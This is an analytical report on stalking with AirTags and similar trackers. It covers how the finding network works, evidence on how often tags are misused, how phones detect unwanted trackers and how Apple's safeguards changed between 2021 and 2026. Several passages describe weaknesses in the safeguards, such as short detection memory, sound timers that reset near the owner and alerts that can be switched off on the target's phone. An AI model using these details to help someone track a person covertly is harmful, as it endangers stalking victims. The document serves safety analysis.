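# Responding to misuse after release: what tracker-enabled stalking can teach companies that deploy AI

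## How do item trackers work, and why are they useful to stalkers?

Item trackers are small devices, about the size of a coin or a bank card, that report their location to their owner. Apple, Samsung, Tile and other companies sell them for finding keys, wallets and luggage, but some buyers have used them to follow people. *DULT Threat Model* (Delano, Lowell and Prabhu, 2026) describes a scenario based on a composite of reports from the field. A parent leaves an abusive partner, moves to a flat two towns away and keeps the address secret. The former partner meets the children at a public playground, hides a tracker on one of them, and two days later is pounding on the new door. Delano, Lowell and Prabhu wrote the scenario for Detecting Unwanted Location Trackers (DULT), a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet.

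That tracker had not malfunctioned. It finds a lost bag and a person who has fled in the same way, which makes it dual-use, meaning that one function serves both legitimate and harmful purposes. Misuse after release occurs when customers use a working product to cause harm after it has gone on sale. This differs from a defect because a maker can replace a faulty battery, but it cannot remove the ability to locate things without removing what people bought the tracker for. The history of trackers helps show what a company can do about such misuse and how well it works. Companies that deploy AI systems now face the same problem, and some of what phone makers learned may carry over to them.

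### From a Bluetooth signal to a point on a map

An AirTag, Apple's tracker, has no GPS receiver and no mobile connection. It depends on other people's phones for both, and the phones that do this work make up a finding network. Apple calls its network Find My; Samsung runs a similar one on its Galaxy devices. Heinrich, Bittner and Hollick (2022), in *AirGuard*, describe how Apple's version works, and Apple's own security documentation agrees with them on the main steps:

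1. During pairing, the tag receives a pair of cryptographic keys, one private and one public, along with a random secret. These generate a long series of further key pairs, which the owner's devices can reproduce at any time.
2. When the tag loses its Bluetooth connection to the owner's phone, it waits 15 minutes and then enters the separated state, in which it broadcasts its current public key. The key changes at intervals, so that strangers cannot follow the tag by its broadcast name.
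3. A passing stranger's iPhone picks up the broadcast, looks up its own position, encrypts that position using the tag's public key and uploads the result to Apple. The stranger notices nothing.
4. The owner opens the Find My app. The owner's device works out which keys the tag has been broadcasting, asks Apple's server for any reports filed under those keys, and decrypts them.

The owner's map therefore shows the position of a stranger's phone, which may be some tens of metres from the tag. If several phones have sent reports, the app combines their reports into a better estimate.

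The encryption method lets two devices compute the same secret without sending it. The tag's current private key is a number *d*, and its public key is *P* = *dG*, where *G* is a publicly known point on an elliptic curve. The stranger's phone picks a one-time private number *e*, computes *eP*, and uses that value to encrypt its location. It uploads the encrypted location with *E* = *eG*. The owner's device, which holds *d*, computes *dE* and gets the same value, because *eP* = *edG* = *dE*. Apple's server stores *E* and a hash (a scrambled fingerprint) of *P*, but it has neither *d* nor *e*, and there is no known practical way to compute the shared value without one of them.

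Apple stores the location reports but cannot read them, provided it keeps its promise not to access users' private keys. The promise matters because the keys pass between an owner's devices through Apple's iCloud service, in encrypted form. Heinrich and colleagues knew of no evidence that Apple had broken the promise, and concluded that it should not be able to decrypt the reports.

The design protects the owner's privacy, but it also limits who can detect stalking. Apple cannot read the tags' locations, so it cannot search its servers for a tag that spends every night at an address its owner has never visited. It also does not know whose phone reported the tag. A company that could read the locations might look for such patterns, but it would then have a continuous record of where its customers' belongings are, and often where the customers are too. Under Apple's design, the target's own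 phone is best placed to detect a hidden tracker, because it travels with the tag and can pick up its broadcasts.

### What changed in April 2021

People could buy GPS trackers decades before Apple announced the AirTag on 20 April 2021 (Apple, 2021). A GPS tracker calculates its own position from satellite signals and sends it out over a mobile or satellite link, which takes extra hardware and a lot of power. In *The Hidden Cost of Location Tracking*, Gerhardt and Fassl (2025) describe the older devices as more expensive, bulkier, and harder to get and use, but they don't quantify the difference. They also mention the psychological barrier of deciding to buy a dedicated stalking device. This seems plausible, since people don't have to explain why they own an item tracker that is meant for finding keys.

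The AirTag cost $29, or $99 for four. It was about 3 cm across, ran for over a year on a replaceable coin battery, and paired with an iPhone when the owner held the two close together. The larger change was the network used to find it. Bluetooth trackers had existed for years, and their makers already used customers' phones to find lost tags. But only people who had installed the maker's app took part, and Apple's rules kept those apps from scanning for Bluetooth devices in the background on iPhones. Apple built the finding function into its own operating system and switched it on by default. Apple said the network had nearly a billion devices at launch, so an iPhone would soon pass a tag left almost anywhere in a rich country's cities.

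Delano and colleagues note that GPS trackers are more precise than AirTags and can follow a target in real time, and they do not need nearby phones. The AirTag made a weaker kind of tracking cheap and common. Apple foresaw some of the danger and included warnings for iPhone users from launch. The current model, which Apple (2026) introduced in January 2026, still costs $29 and still encrypts its location reports. Its longer Bluetooth range helps any owner, including a stalker. Its speaker is 50 percent louder, which should also help a target find a hidden tag.

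### How closely a tracker could follow a person

*I Tag, You Tag, Everybody Tags!* (Ibrahim, Varvello and colleagues, 2023) measured how much a stalker could learn from such a device, for which the evidence had previously been anecdotal. Between March and August 2022, four volunteers each carried an Android phone with an AirTag and a Samsung SmartTag attached to its cover. Together they covered 9,378 km in 120 days of data, across 20 cities in six countries. Each phone recorded its GPS position every five seconds and could not itself report either tag's location. Once a minute, the researchers' software opened the owner's apps and recorded the tag locations they showed. The researchers then counted how often the app's location fell within a given distance of the true one, and how long that took.

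The tags were poor at tracking someone live. Within one minute, they gave a position accurate to 10 metres only about 2% of the time. Within about ten minutes, they gave one accurate to 100 metres only 55% of the time. After an hour, however, an owner could retrace about half of a person's movements to within 10 metres. Apple's and Samsung's tags performed about equally well. Both worked best at walking pace. They did worse in vehicles, because a passing phone needs a little time to pick up the signal, and also late at night.

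These tags were poorly suited to intercepting a moving person, but they could show where someone lives, works or spends Tuesday evenings, because people stay in such places for hours. The former partner in the playground scenario needed only one good location within two days.

The study had only four volunteers, and its results depended on how many suitable phones happened to be near them. The researchers discarded all data recorded within 300 metres of where the volunteers slept, 65% of the total, so that a neighbour's or relative's phone would not distort the results by repeatedly reporting the same tag. Those repeated reports would help a stalker, so the published figures probably understate how easily a tag reveals a home. On the other hand, Apple's app at the time showed only the latest location and kept no history. To reconstruct half of someone's day, an owner would have had to keep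 checking the app or write software like the researchers' own. The study also tested the tags and networks of 2022, and the newer AirTag may well perform better.

### Who stalks whom

Official surveys show who is likely to be using a hidden tracker, but not how common the trackers are, because they count stalking of every kind, from threatening letters to loitering outside a house. The latest estimate from the Office for National Statistics is that 2.9% of people aged 16 and over in England and Wales, about 1.4 million, experienced stalking in the year to March 2025. The police recorded 143,704 stalking offences in the following year, roughly a tenth of the survey estimate. The survey counts two or more incidents that cause distress, fear or alarm, and some of these would not meet the threshold for a recorded crime. Many victims also never go to the police.

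The Office for National Statistics (2024) found that 4% of women and 2.3% of men had experienced stalking in the year to March 2024. A partner or former partner was responsible in 21% of cases and a family member in 9%.

American survey data put the share of partners higher, at least over a lifetime. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, surveyed 15,609 adults in 2023 and 2024. According to Zhang Kudon, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The National Intimate Partner and Sexual Violence Survey*, an intimate partner had at some point stalked 12.2% of women and 4.2% of men. VAWnet's *National Intimate Partner and Sexual Violence Survey* (2025), which summarizes another brief from the same survey, gives figures of 22.5% and 9.7% for stalking by anyone. Dividing 12.2% by 22.5% suggests that a little over half of the women who had ever been stalked had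 a partner or former partner among their stalkers. Only 16.5% of the people the CDC approached responded, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain.

In CDC's older *2016/2017 Report on Stalking*, 43.4% of female victims named a current or former partner as their stalker, 40.6% an acquaintance and 18.7% a stranger, with some naming more than one. The partner share is probably higher than the British 21% largely because the CDC figures cover a lifetime, which allows more time for at least one partner to become a stalker. A US Bureau of Justice Statistics survey covering only 2016 is closer to the British result, with 21% of victims stalked by former partners and 7% by current ones. By any of these figures, the typical stalker is someone the victim knows, and watching is a large part of what stalkers do. CDC's *Stalking*, an overview for the public, reports that 78% of female victims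 had been followed, watched or spied on.

This matters for the design of safeguards, because partners differ from strangers in their access to the victim and in what they want to learn. A stranger must first get a tracker into someone's coat or car, and usually wants to find out where the person lives. A partner already knows the address and has plenty of chances to hide a tracker, which can then reveal departures from routine, such as a visit to a police station or a domestic violence agency. If the victim moves to a secret address after a separation, the former partner can use visits with the children to find it.

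A partner may also have access to the target's phone, where any warning will appear. Delano and colleagues cite a 2018 study of abuse survivors in which 72% reported that an abuser had forced or coerced them into sharing passwords, 67% that an abuser had got into their accounts remotely, and 41% that an abuser they lived with had secretly gone through their device. Although these percentages do not describe partners in general, they describe the people a tracking alert most needs to protect. An abuser with this access can see the alert first or notice that the target has installed a scanning app. The abuser may not even need to plant a tracker. Logging in to the account for the target's own key-ring tracker gives the same information and triggers no warning, because the system treats the tracker as being with its owner.

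Alerts are also harder to design for people who live together. Trackers do not set off alerts while they are near their owner's devices, because otherwise members of a household would get false alarms, or warnings where there is no misuse, about each other's keys every day. But if the owner lives with the target, a tracker hidden in their shared car also spends most of its time near its owner. The target may then get no alert for long periods, which makes this a missed case, or misuse that produces no warning. A rule that reduces one kind of error tends to increase the other. False alarms also matter for people at risk because, as Delano and colleagues point out, a user whose phone keeps warning about a fellow passenger's luggage may stop taking the warnings seriously.

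## Was the misuse foreseen, and how did its scale become known?

The danger of AirTag stalking was recognized before Apple released the product, though its extent became known only afterward. Apple had built in anti-stalking warnings before it sold any tags, and domestic violence specialists had raised the alarm by the day before sales began.

### What Apple and its critics knew by May 2021

When Apple announced the AirTag, ten days before sales began on 30 April 2021, it described features to discourage unwanted tracking and called them an industry first. An iPhone would notify its user if someone else's AirTag was travelling with them. A tag that had been away from its owner for an extended period would make a sound when moved, and anyone who found it could tap it with a phone to learn how to disable it. Apple presented the sound as the protection for people without an Apple device, so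 it knew that its phone alerts would not reach them.

Eva Galperin, director of cybersecurity at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said in a February 2022 interview that she had been worried before the release, as soon as she worked out how the tags operated. Lauren Hughes and an anonymous second plaintiff quote the interview in their *Class Action Complaint* against Apple (Hughes and Doe, 2022), in which they allege that stalkers tracked them with AirTags.

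Hughes and Doe also cite dated warnings, which are stronger evidence than a recollection. On 29 April 2021 the magazine Fast Company published the concerns of two specialists at the National Network to End Domestic Violence, a US organisation. Erica Olsen explained that stalking and assault can escalate when someone leaves an abuser, and that people who leave need to avoid being found. Corbin Streett said Apple seemed to have planned for a stranger in the street and not for "the person you come home to every day".

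Geoffrey Fowler, a technology columnist at the Washington Post, then tested the safeguards. According to MacRumors' *AirTag Anti-Stalking Measures 'Just Aren't Sufficient' Says Washington Post Report* (2021), he carried a hidden AirTag for a week while a colleague followed him on a map. The map updated every few minutes, to within about half a block, and showed his exact location when he was at home. Fowler's iPhone warned him, but the tag itself stayed silent for three days, then chirped for 15 seconds at about the volume of a conversation and went quiet for several hours. Pressing on the top of the tag muffled the sound. The three-day count restarted whenever the tag came near its owner's phone, so a tag planted by someone who lived with the target might never make a sound. Android users received no phone alerts.

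Apple's vice president of iPhone marketing, Kaiann Drance, told Fowler that the company could keep improving the timing and logic of its "proactive deterrents". She would not say whether Apple had consulted domestic abuse experts. Galperin thought it had not. She told the Post that Apple would have made different choices if it had talked to "even a single expert in intimate partner abuse", a comment Carpenter (2022) recalled in *Domestic violence advocates worried stalkers would use Apple’s AirTags*. A week later Albert Fox Cahn, who runs the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, urged Apple in WIRED's *Apple's AirTags Are a Gift to Stalkers* to give abuse survivors and experts a central place in product development.

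Lawsuits later revealed some of what Apple's staff had written about unwanted tracking. MacRumors' *Apple Faces Dozens of Lawsuits Over AirTag Stalking After Class Action Denied* reports that more than 30 people filed individual suits after a judge refused to let the Hughes case proceed as a class action. Their filings draw on internal documents from that case. In one, Apple conceded that it "should have consulted domestic abuse organizations" about unwanted tracking before it released the product. If the quotation is fair, it answers the question that Drance declined to answer. But the plaintiffs' lawyers chose it, and MacRumors doesn't say who wrote it or when.

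Another internal remark, that the safeguards would only "deter as opposed to prevent malicious use", was consistent with Apple's public statements. Drance had publicly called the safeguards deterrents, and the launch announcement promised only to discourage unwanted tracking. The remark matters mainly because Hughes and Doe accuse Apple of promoting the AirTag as "stalker-proof". Their evidence is a set of headlines from 22 April 2021, some of them above interviews with Apple executives, but the headline writers may have chosen the word themselves.

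By mid-May 2021, outsiders had identified the danger and several reasons the safeguards would fail: victims might live with their stalker, use an Android phone or miss the AirTag's faint sound. By February 2022, other problems had emerged. Apple had learned that people were getting alerts after borrowing a relative's keys or riding in a car where someone had left AirPods, and online sellers were offering AirTags with disabled speakers. No one yet knew how many people were being tracked.

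### Counting the cases

Apple's *An update on AirTag and unwanted tracking* (February 2022) described misuse as "rare", based on the company's own knowledge and its discussions with police, but gave no number. Misuse could be rare as a share of tags and still affect many people. If, for illustration, Apple had sold 50 million tags and stalkers were using one in every thousand, 50,000 people would be tracked against their will.

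Apple's own knowledge was also limited. Because it cannot read the tags' locations, it learned of misuse only when customers wrote in or police asked it to identify the account behind a tag's serial number. A case reached Apple through the police only if the target found the tag and reported it, and the officer knew that Apple could trace it, so many must have been missed.

Two months later, Motherboard, VICE's technology site, published a count that did not depend on Apple, in *Police Records Show Women Are Being Stalked With Apple AirTags*. Its journalists asked dozens of large US police departments for every record mentioning AirTags over an eight-month period. Eight departments supplied records, containing 150 reports. In 50 of them, a woman had called the police because her phone had alerted her to an unknown AirTag moving with her. Half of those women could name a man they strongly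 suspected, usually a former partner. Only one of the 150 reports came from a man who suspected an ex-girlfriend.

The records also showed how stalkers used the tags. Most of the tags women found were in or on cars. One woman heard beeping whenever she drove, found the tag and confronted a former partner, who admitted planting it to see whether she was "cheating". Others had noticed an ex turning up wherever they went. One of them took her car to a mechanic, who found the AirTag. Some responding officers did not seem to know what an AirTag was or how to disable it.

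Schneier, in *AirTags Are Used for Stalking Far More than Previously Reported*, called this the "first vaguely scientific survey" of the problem, which seems about right. It used records rather than anecdotes, but it covered only the eight departments that happened to comply, and not all of the 150 reports were about stalking. Some, though fewer than half, concerned robberies and thefts, such as a stolen bag with an AirTag in it. A few callers had received an alert but could not find a tag, and some of those callers had heard about the danger on the news.

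Later accounts lost these distinctions. IAPP's *Apple faces class-action lawsuit over AirTag privacy concerns* (2024) quotes a plaintiff's lawyer as saying that at least 150 police reports described AirTags "being used to stalk victims". That figure is almost certainly Motherboard's total, which includes thefts. iDrop News' *Investigation Reveals Apple AirTag Anti-Stalking Protections Work, But Not as Often* wrongly took the 50 alerts in 150 reports as a sign that the alerts were failing most of the time. A woman whose handbag was stolen would not have received a tracking alert about her own tag. Excluding thefts would raise the share of reports that involved alerts, but even that share could not measure how often alerts work, because people who never discovered a tag did not call the police about one.

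Carpenter used the Motherboard records to estimate a national figure. Motherboard did not name its eight departments, but eight local departments could serve at most about 7% of the US population, the share served by the eight largest. Fifty reports in eight months is 75 a year, and dividing by 0.07 gives a little over 1,000 a year nationally. This figure counts only women who received an alert and then called the police. It also assumes that the departments that replied were typical, which nobody has checked. Carpenter's own estimate was looser, at least hundreds of cases and more likely thousands.

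The largest figure comes from the recent lawsuits. According to MacRumors, the plaintiffs state that Apple received more than 40,000 stalking reports between April 2021 and April 2024, or about 36 a day. This is far more than one would expect from the police records, but contacting Apple is much easier than going to the police, and Apple sells AirTags in many countries. The total makes it hard to treat the problem as a handful of incidents, but MacRumors does not explain what Apple counted as a report. One person might have contacted the company five times, and another might have asked about an alert that turned out to come from a neighbour's luggage. Because the total covers three years, we also can't tell how many reports Apple had received by February 2022, when it called misuse rare.

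Heinrich and colleagues collected data independently of Apple and the police. They built an Android app, also called AirGuard, that warns users about Apple trackers, and some users agreed to donate their data. The app could estimate how long a tracker had been following each donor, but it could not distinguish a stalker's tag from a friend's. Only five users reported where they had found an identified tracker: four in or on a car and one in a backpack. People who install such an app are also more likely than others to suspect that someone is tracking them, so even complete answers would not have shown how common this kind of stalking is among the public.

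These counts don't measure how serious the cases were. Hughes and Doe cite news reports of two killings in 2022. In Akron, Ohio, a man hid an AirTag in his former girlfriend's car, followed her and shot her. In Indianapolis, a woman used an AirTag to follow her boyfriend to a bar and ran him over.

### Who was buying trackers in New South Wales

The NSW Crime Commission's *Project Hakea* (2024) examined who bought trackers. The Commission, which investigates organised crime in the Australian state of New South Wales, used its legal powers to obtain sales records from 20 retailers, covering 5,663 tracking devices sold since the start of 2023. It found 3,147 of the customers in the state police database. Of these, 37% had a relevant adverse record, and police had listed almost 25% as a person of interest in at least one domestic violence incident. On the day of purchase, 126 customers were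 defendants under an apprehended violence order, which a court makes to protect one person from another.

These figures come from sales records for GPS devices, mostly magnetic ones that attach to the underside of a car. The Commission did not review sales of Bluetooth tags such as AirTags, but TechSpot opened its coverage by describing AirTags and Samsung's tags as especially popular with organised crime groups and perpetrators of domestic violence. The Commission also deliberately approached retailers that criminals were known or likely to use. Customers of an ordinary electronics shop would presumably be more law-abiding.

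A police record also doesn't show what someone did with a tracker. A man with a history of violence may have bought one to protect his trailer from theft. Police had charged only two of the 3,147 customers with surveillance device offences, and neither charge went ahead. The comparison within the sample is stronger evidence, since 41% of the 100 customers who bought the most devices had a police record relating to domestic violence, against 25% of all customers. The orders in force on the day of purchase are also hard to dismiss, because some people bought a tracker within days of a court telling them to stay away from someone.

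According to the Commission, police in the state charged 96 people with unlawfully using a tracking device between 2010 and 2023, in 97 incidents. Domestic violence accounted for 79 of these and organised crime for 14. Fourteen of the people charged had used AirTags, all since April 2021. The Commission judged that the AirTag's arrival had almost certainly contributed to a rise in charges. In three-quarters of the domestic cases, the tracking began after a separation, usually within three months, which is when Olsen had warned that it would be most dangerous.

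Fourteen people in almost three years is a tiny number beside 40,000 reports, even allowing for the size of the state. The Commission regards charges as a gross undercount of the misuse. It cites an Australian survey in which one in three people who had experienced abuse through technology told nobody, and more than 90% did not go to the police.

The latest published figures on trackers cover charges up to the end of 2023 and reports to Apple up to April 2024. Official stalking statistics are more recent, but they do not separate trackers from other methods.

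### Why a warning produces a report

All of these sources except the sales records depend on somebody discovering a tracker. The number of genuine reports is roughly the number of people tracked, multiplied by the share who find out and by the share of those who then tell someone. A safety feature that changes the share who find out therefore changes the number of reports, even if the amount of stalking stays the same.

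Two hypothetical products are each used to track 1,000 people. One sends alerts, and 500 of the targets find out. The other sends none, and only 50 find out, perhaps because a mechanic spots the device. If a tenth of those who find out go to the police, which is slightly more than the Australian survey suggests, there will be 50 police reports about the product with alerts and five about the other, making the safer product look ten times as dangerous. If the maker of the safer product then improves the alerts so that 800 people find out, reports rise by 60% without any increase in stalking.

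When Motherboard showed Galperin its findings, she said people were finding AirTags because Apple's safeguards were finally working, not by chance, and some of the people warned were going to the police. An alert also gave them something to show an officer, which stalking victims often lack. She still called the launch "completely ridiculous" because it took no account of domestic violence and left out people who did not use Apple products.

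GPS trackers have no anti-stalking features such as alerts, so the only easy way to find one is to search for it. In more than a dozen of the police investigations that the Commission reviewed in New South Wales, the victim learned of the device because the man who planted it told her. Some of these men used this to intimidate her. Men who kept quiet were much more likely to be missing from the figures.

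Official definitions can also leave out these cases. The survey for England and Wales counts incidents that cause fear, alarm or distress, and a tracker the victim has not discovered does not cause any of these. The NSW Government's *Minns Labor Government cracking down on domestic violence offenders and organised criminals* announced a bill, in response to Project Hakea, to make covert monitoring a crime even if the victim does not know about it.

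Stalking with AirTags can also go uncounted. *Oregon woman sues Apple over ‘AirTag stalking claims* (Sellers, 2026) describes a woman who alleges that her former boyfriend taped an AirTag under her car, where it stayed until a vehicle inspection in January. *AirTag stalking victim says iPhone didn't warn her, so she's suing Apple* (AppleInsider, 2026) reports her claim that she never received a warning. If that is correct, the case became known only because someone inspected the car.

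False alarms, by contrast, inflate the number of reports. Police in Dearborn, Michigan, reported a rise in calls about AirTags in January 2022 but cautioned that some callers had probably detected a nearby tag that was not following them. News coverage can add to the false alarms, because people who have read about AirTag stalking are more likely to call the police about an ambiguous alert. The reports therefore include some false alarms and miss many people who were being tracked. Without knowing the size of either group, one cannot infer the number of victims from the 40,000 reports.

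### Did AirTags draw attention because they were safer?

Apple's defenders rely on the reporting effect. iDrop News argued that AirTags received disproportionate attention, and that most people knew about the stalking only because of Apple's efforts to prevent it. The premise has good support. Fowler accepted that Apple had done more than its competitor Tile. Tile announced anti-stalking features for its own app only in March 2022, almost a year after the AirTag went on sale. Motherboard had asked police only for records that mentioned AirTags, so its review could not have found a woman tracked with a Tile or a GPS device.

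Tracking was also growing before Apple entered the market. The Crime Commission cites a national survey of Australian domestic violence workers that found a 245% increase between 2015 and 2020 in victims tracked with GPS apps or devices.

Critics reply that better warnings do not make up for a more powerful product. Cahn told Motherboard that Apple had made stalking cheaper and easier than ever, and that its marketing had introduced trackers to abusers who would not otherwise have heard of them. Fowler told CBS News, in *Apple AirTags "terrifyingly good" at tracking stuff*, that the scale of Apple's finding network set its tags apart from Tile's. Mary Beth Becker-Lauth, who works for the domestic violence organisation Women's Advocates, said that until fairly recently, the abusers who tracked women in her programme had nearly always worked in IT or been very good with technology.

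Her observation comes from a single programme, but it is important because alerts cannot easily explain it. Better detection would reveal more stalkers of every kind. It would not by itself shift the mix from technical experts to ordinary ex-boyfriends, unless the experts had always been easier to catch, which seems unlikely. Cahn's point about price is weaker, because by 2024 shops in New South Wales were selling GPS trackers for as little as 30 Australian dollars, although some of the cheap ones needed a paid subscription.

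Alerts probably made AirTag stalking more visible than other kinds, and the AirTag probably also made tracking easy enough for people who would not have managed it before. The reports are not enough to determine how much each effect contributed to the number of reports, because no one has comparable figures for a tracker without alerts.

Cahn wanted Apple to stop selling AirTags. iDrop News objected that stalkers would turn to other trackers and the public would stop hearing about the problem. Sales records from New South Wales partly support this objection, since people under court orders were already buying devices that never warn anyone. But a stalker who uses an AirTag because it is handy may not go looking for a magnetic GPS unit, so withdrawing the product might well prevent some stalking, although reports would fall by more than the stalking itself.

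## How does a phone detect a tracker that is following someone?

A phone detects a hidden tracker by picking up the same broadcast name in several places over time. The name doesn't show who owns the tracker or why it is there. A tag in the lining of a target's coat sends the same kind of signal as a tag on keys borrowed from a friend, so detection depends on the rule the phone applies and on how long the tag keeps one name.

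### From a broadcast to a warning

Apple does not publish its rule. Heinrich and colleagues worked it out by reading an iPhone's system logs and decompiling the relevant part of iOS, Apple's phone software. They studied version 15.2, from December 2021, which worked as follows:

1. The tag enters the separated state and starts to broadcast its whole key. During the 15 minutes before that, it sends only part of the key, which is too little for strangers' phones to report its location. Other people's iPhones can now check whether the tag is following them.
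2. The target's iPhone scans for Bluetooth signals every one to five minutes. It ignores its own user's tags, whose keys it has calculated in advance. It stores the other broadcasts along with its own location and whether its user is walking or driving.
3. Every two to five minutes, the iPhone reviews the tags it has picked up in the last 15 minutes. By default, a tag counts as suspicious if it has travelled with the user for more than 10 minutes and more than 840 metres. A separate check runs when the user arrives somewhere, and flags any tag that was also present at the previous stop.
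4. The iPhone then either warns its user or holds the alert back and keeps watching.

The researchers could read the default thresholds, but the software can change them, and the researchers could not see the values in use at any moment. Companies still disclose little about these details. *SoK*, a review of finding networks (Kumar, Ortega Pérez and colleagues, 2026), describes the same basic method at Apple, Google and Samsung, but notes that each company may add undisclosed conditions, such as the time of day or the phone's battery level.

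The 15-minute memory may explain why some trackers in cars escape detection. Heinrich and colleagues glued an AirTag inside a car's fuel cap and took two half-hour drives, three and a half hours apart. The iPhone never warned them, even when they got home. They suspected the phone had lost its record of the tag between drives. But each drive should have exceeded both default thresholds, so the thresholds had probably changed as well. They suggested that phones check all the broadcasts from the current day, which would help detect trackers hidden in cars, a common hiding place.

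An alert also depends on the phone's settings. According to Apple's user guide *Detect unwanted trackers*, an iPhone needs Bluetooth, Location Services, Find My and tracking notifications switched on, and airplane mode off. An abuser who can unlock the target's phone could therefore stop the alerts by changing one setting. If an alert appears, the target can make the tag play a sound or, on some iPhones, follow directions to it. Holding the phone against the tag brings up the tag's serial number and part of the owner's phone number or email address.

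### Why the warning often waits until the target is home

On the day AirTags went on sale, Apple explained part of the alert's timing, saying it would appear when the user reached home or another place the iPhone had learned they often visit (MacRumors, *Privacy Alert for Unknown AirTag Triggers When a User Returns Home*, 2021).

In tests, the timing of alerts varied with location and time of day. When Heinrich and colleagues carried an AirTag in a coat pocket, the iPhone flagged it early but delayed the alert for an hour and 45 minutes, until they got home. On another trip, they carried the tag in a backpack and stayed away from home for six hours. The alert came after four and a quarter hours, when the iPhone had already recorded the tag at 87 locations. Shafqat, Gerzon and colleagues found in *Track You* that alerts took more than eight hours during the day and came sooner late at night,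 especially after 11 pm. If the user reached a frequently visited place, the alert came within 10 minutes.

Waiting reduces false alarms. A tag in a fellow passenger's suitcase may travel beside someone for an hour, but it rarely follows them home.

The tag has probably revealed the target's address by the time the alert appears. The target's own iPhone may have reported it. In the version that Heinrich and colleagues studied, the software that sends encrypted location reports to Apple processed each broadcast before passing it on for the stalking check. The tag could therefore reveal the address of a target who lives on an empty lane, even if no stranger's phone passed by.

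This matters most to people who have moved to escape someone, like the parent in the playground scenario. They may also wait longer for the alert, because a phone might need time to learn that a new flat is home. A partner who already knows the address can still track the target's movements for several hours before the alert arrives.

AirGuard, the Android app that Heinrich and colleagues built, warns people sooner. It requires three detections over at least 30 minutes and 400 metres, and does not wait for the user to get home. It gave a warning after 35 minutes in the pocket test and 31 minutes in the backpack test. The researchers expected some false alarms, for instance when a passenger sits near someone else's separated tag on a train. A phone's location reading could also be wrong by several hundred metres indoors, so that a neighbour's tag would seem to be moving with the phone.

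### How rare events make most alerts false

A delay of several hours is easier to justify given how many phones run these checks. In an example with invented numbers, 100 million people carry phones that look for trackers, and on a given day stalkers are tracking 1 in 100,000 of them, or 1,000 people. The rule detects 90% of these cases and wrongly warns 0.1% of everyone else.

The phones then send 900 true alerts and miss 100 people who are being tracked. They also send false alarms to 0.1% of the almost 100 million people who are not being tracked, which is about 100,000 false alarms, so only about 0.9% of the alerts are true.

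If *p* is the share of people being tracked, *D* the detection rate and *F* the false-alarm rate, the share of alerts that are true is *pD* / (*pD* + (1 − *p*)*F*). When tracking is this rare, better detection hardly changes that share. Raising *D* from 90% to 100% would lift it only from 0.9% to 1%, while cutting *F* to a tenth of its value would lift it to about 8%.

The usual way to cut false alarms is to require more evidence before sending an alert, but this also delays or prevents some true alerts. The table extends the example with two stricter rules, one assumed to detect 80% of cases with a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, and the other 60% with a rate of 0.001%.

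| Evidence required | True alerts | People missed | False alarms | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag travels with the user for 10 minutes | 900 | 100 | 100,000 | 0.9% |
| Tag stays with the user for an hour | 800 | 200 | 10,000 | 7% |
| Tag stays for an hour and follows the user home | 600 | 400 | 1,000 | 38% |

Each step cuts false alarms by 90% but doubles the number of people missed. Real rules may not improve so neatly, because longer observation removes only some kinds of false alarm. It rules out the suitcase on the train, but borrowed keys stay with the user for hours and come home with them, just as a planted tag would, so no rule based on movement alone can tell the two apart.

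An alert is also more likely to be true for people at higher risk. Suppose 100,000 people have recently left violent partners, and stalkers are tracking 1 in 100 of them. Under the loosest rule in the table, their phones would send 900 true alerts and 99 false ones, so about 90% of the alerts would be true. A delay that spares most users a pointless scare would therefore do this group more harm than good. Shafqat and colleagues suggested an optional, more aggressive scan for people at risk. This seems sensible, although an abuser who inspects the phone might notice that the scan is on.

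### The tracker's own sound

A phone alert cannot help someone with no phone, an old phone or a phone that does not recognize the tag. To warn them, the tracker itself makes a noise. MacRumors' *AirTags Separated From Owners for Three Days or More Play Audible Sound* (2021) reported that, at launch, an AirTag made this noise only if it moved after three days away from its owner.

In June 2021, less than six weeks after AirTag sales began, Apple shortened the time a tag had to be away from its owner's phone before it made a sound. BGR's *Apple's First Major AirTag Update Addresses Serious Privacy Concerns* quotes the company's announcement that the tag would now sound after a random time between 8 and 24 hours. The timer still restarted whenever the tag came near its owner's phone.

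The new rule gave a target who lived with the stalker a slightly better chance of hearing the tag. Suppose the stalker and the target spend 10 hours apart each working day, and the tag sets a new waiting time whenever they separate, with every value from 8 to 24 hours equally likely. The chance that the wait ends within 10 hours is 2/16, or 12.5%. The chance that this happens at least once in five working days is 1 − 0.875⁵, or about 49%, compared with zero under the three-day rule. Even after the wait ended, the tag would sound only if it moved before the stalker came back, and the target would have to be close enough to hear it.

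*Detecting Unwanted Location Trackers* (Ledvina, Eddinger and colleagues, 2023), a draft written at Apple and Google as a basis for a shared standard, sets out how such a sound should work on any company's tracker. After the random wait of 8 to 24 hours, the tracker checks for movement every 10 seconds. If it detects any, it plays a sound and starts checking twice a second, playing another sound each time it detects movement. After ten sounds or 20 seconds of movement, it goes quiet for six hours, so a target who misses the first burst on a noisy street may not get another until the evening.

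The draft also sets a minimum peak loudness of 60 phon, roughly as loud as a conversation, measured 25 cm from the tracker with nothing in the way. A tag inside a seat or behind a bumper would be much harder to hear.

### What Apple changed between 2021 and 2026

The next changes addressed the people whom phone alerts did not reach. In December 2021 Apple released Tracker Detect, an app for Android phones. It could find an AirTag only if the user started a scan, so it was of little use to people who had no reason to suspect they were being tracked. The user then had to wait 10 minutes before making the tag play a sound. Heinrich and colleagues found that only the app imposed this wait; the tag could have played the sound immediately.

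In the February 2022 statement that called misuse rare, Apple said it planned to warn iPhone users earlier, make the tag's sound louder and help people find an unknown tag by showing its distance and direction. It also planned to show an alert on the iPhone when a nearby tag made its automatic sound, in case the target could not hear the tag or someone had tampered with its speaker.

Apple added the louder tones later that year, according to Digital Trends' *Apple rolls out another promised AirTag safety update*. Apple's *What's new in firmware updates for AirTag* shows that a later update added the directions and the alert linked to the sound. Both need iOS 16.2, which Apple released in December 2022. The alert appears only if the iPhone is awake when the tag sounds.

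Apple did not say how much earlier the ordinary alerts became. In 2023, Shafqat and colleagues reported daytime waits of more than eight hours, so either the improvement was small or they ran their tests before it took effect.

Automatic alerts began to work across both major phone systems in May 2024, three years after the AirTag went on sale. Apple (2024) announced that iPhones with iOS 17.5 and phones with Android 6.0 or later would warn their users about unknown trackers that met the shared specification, whichever system the tracker was paired with. Until then, the tag's sound had been the only automatic warning for Android users, and it remained the only one for people without a smartphone.

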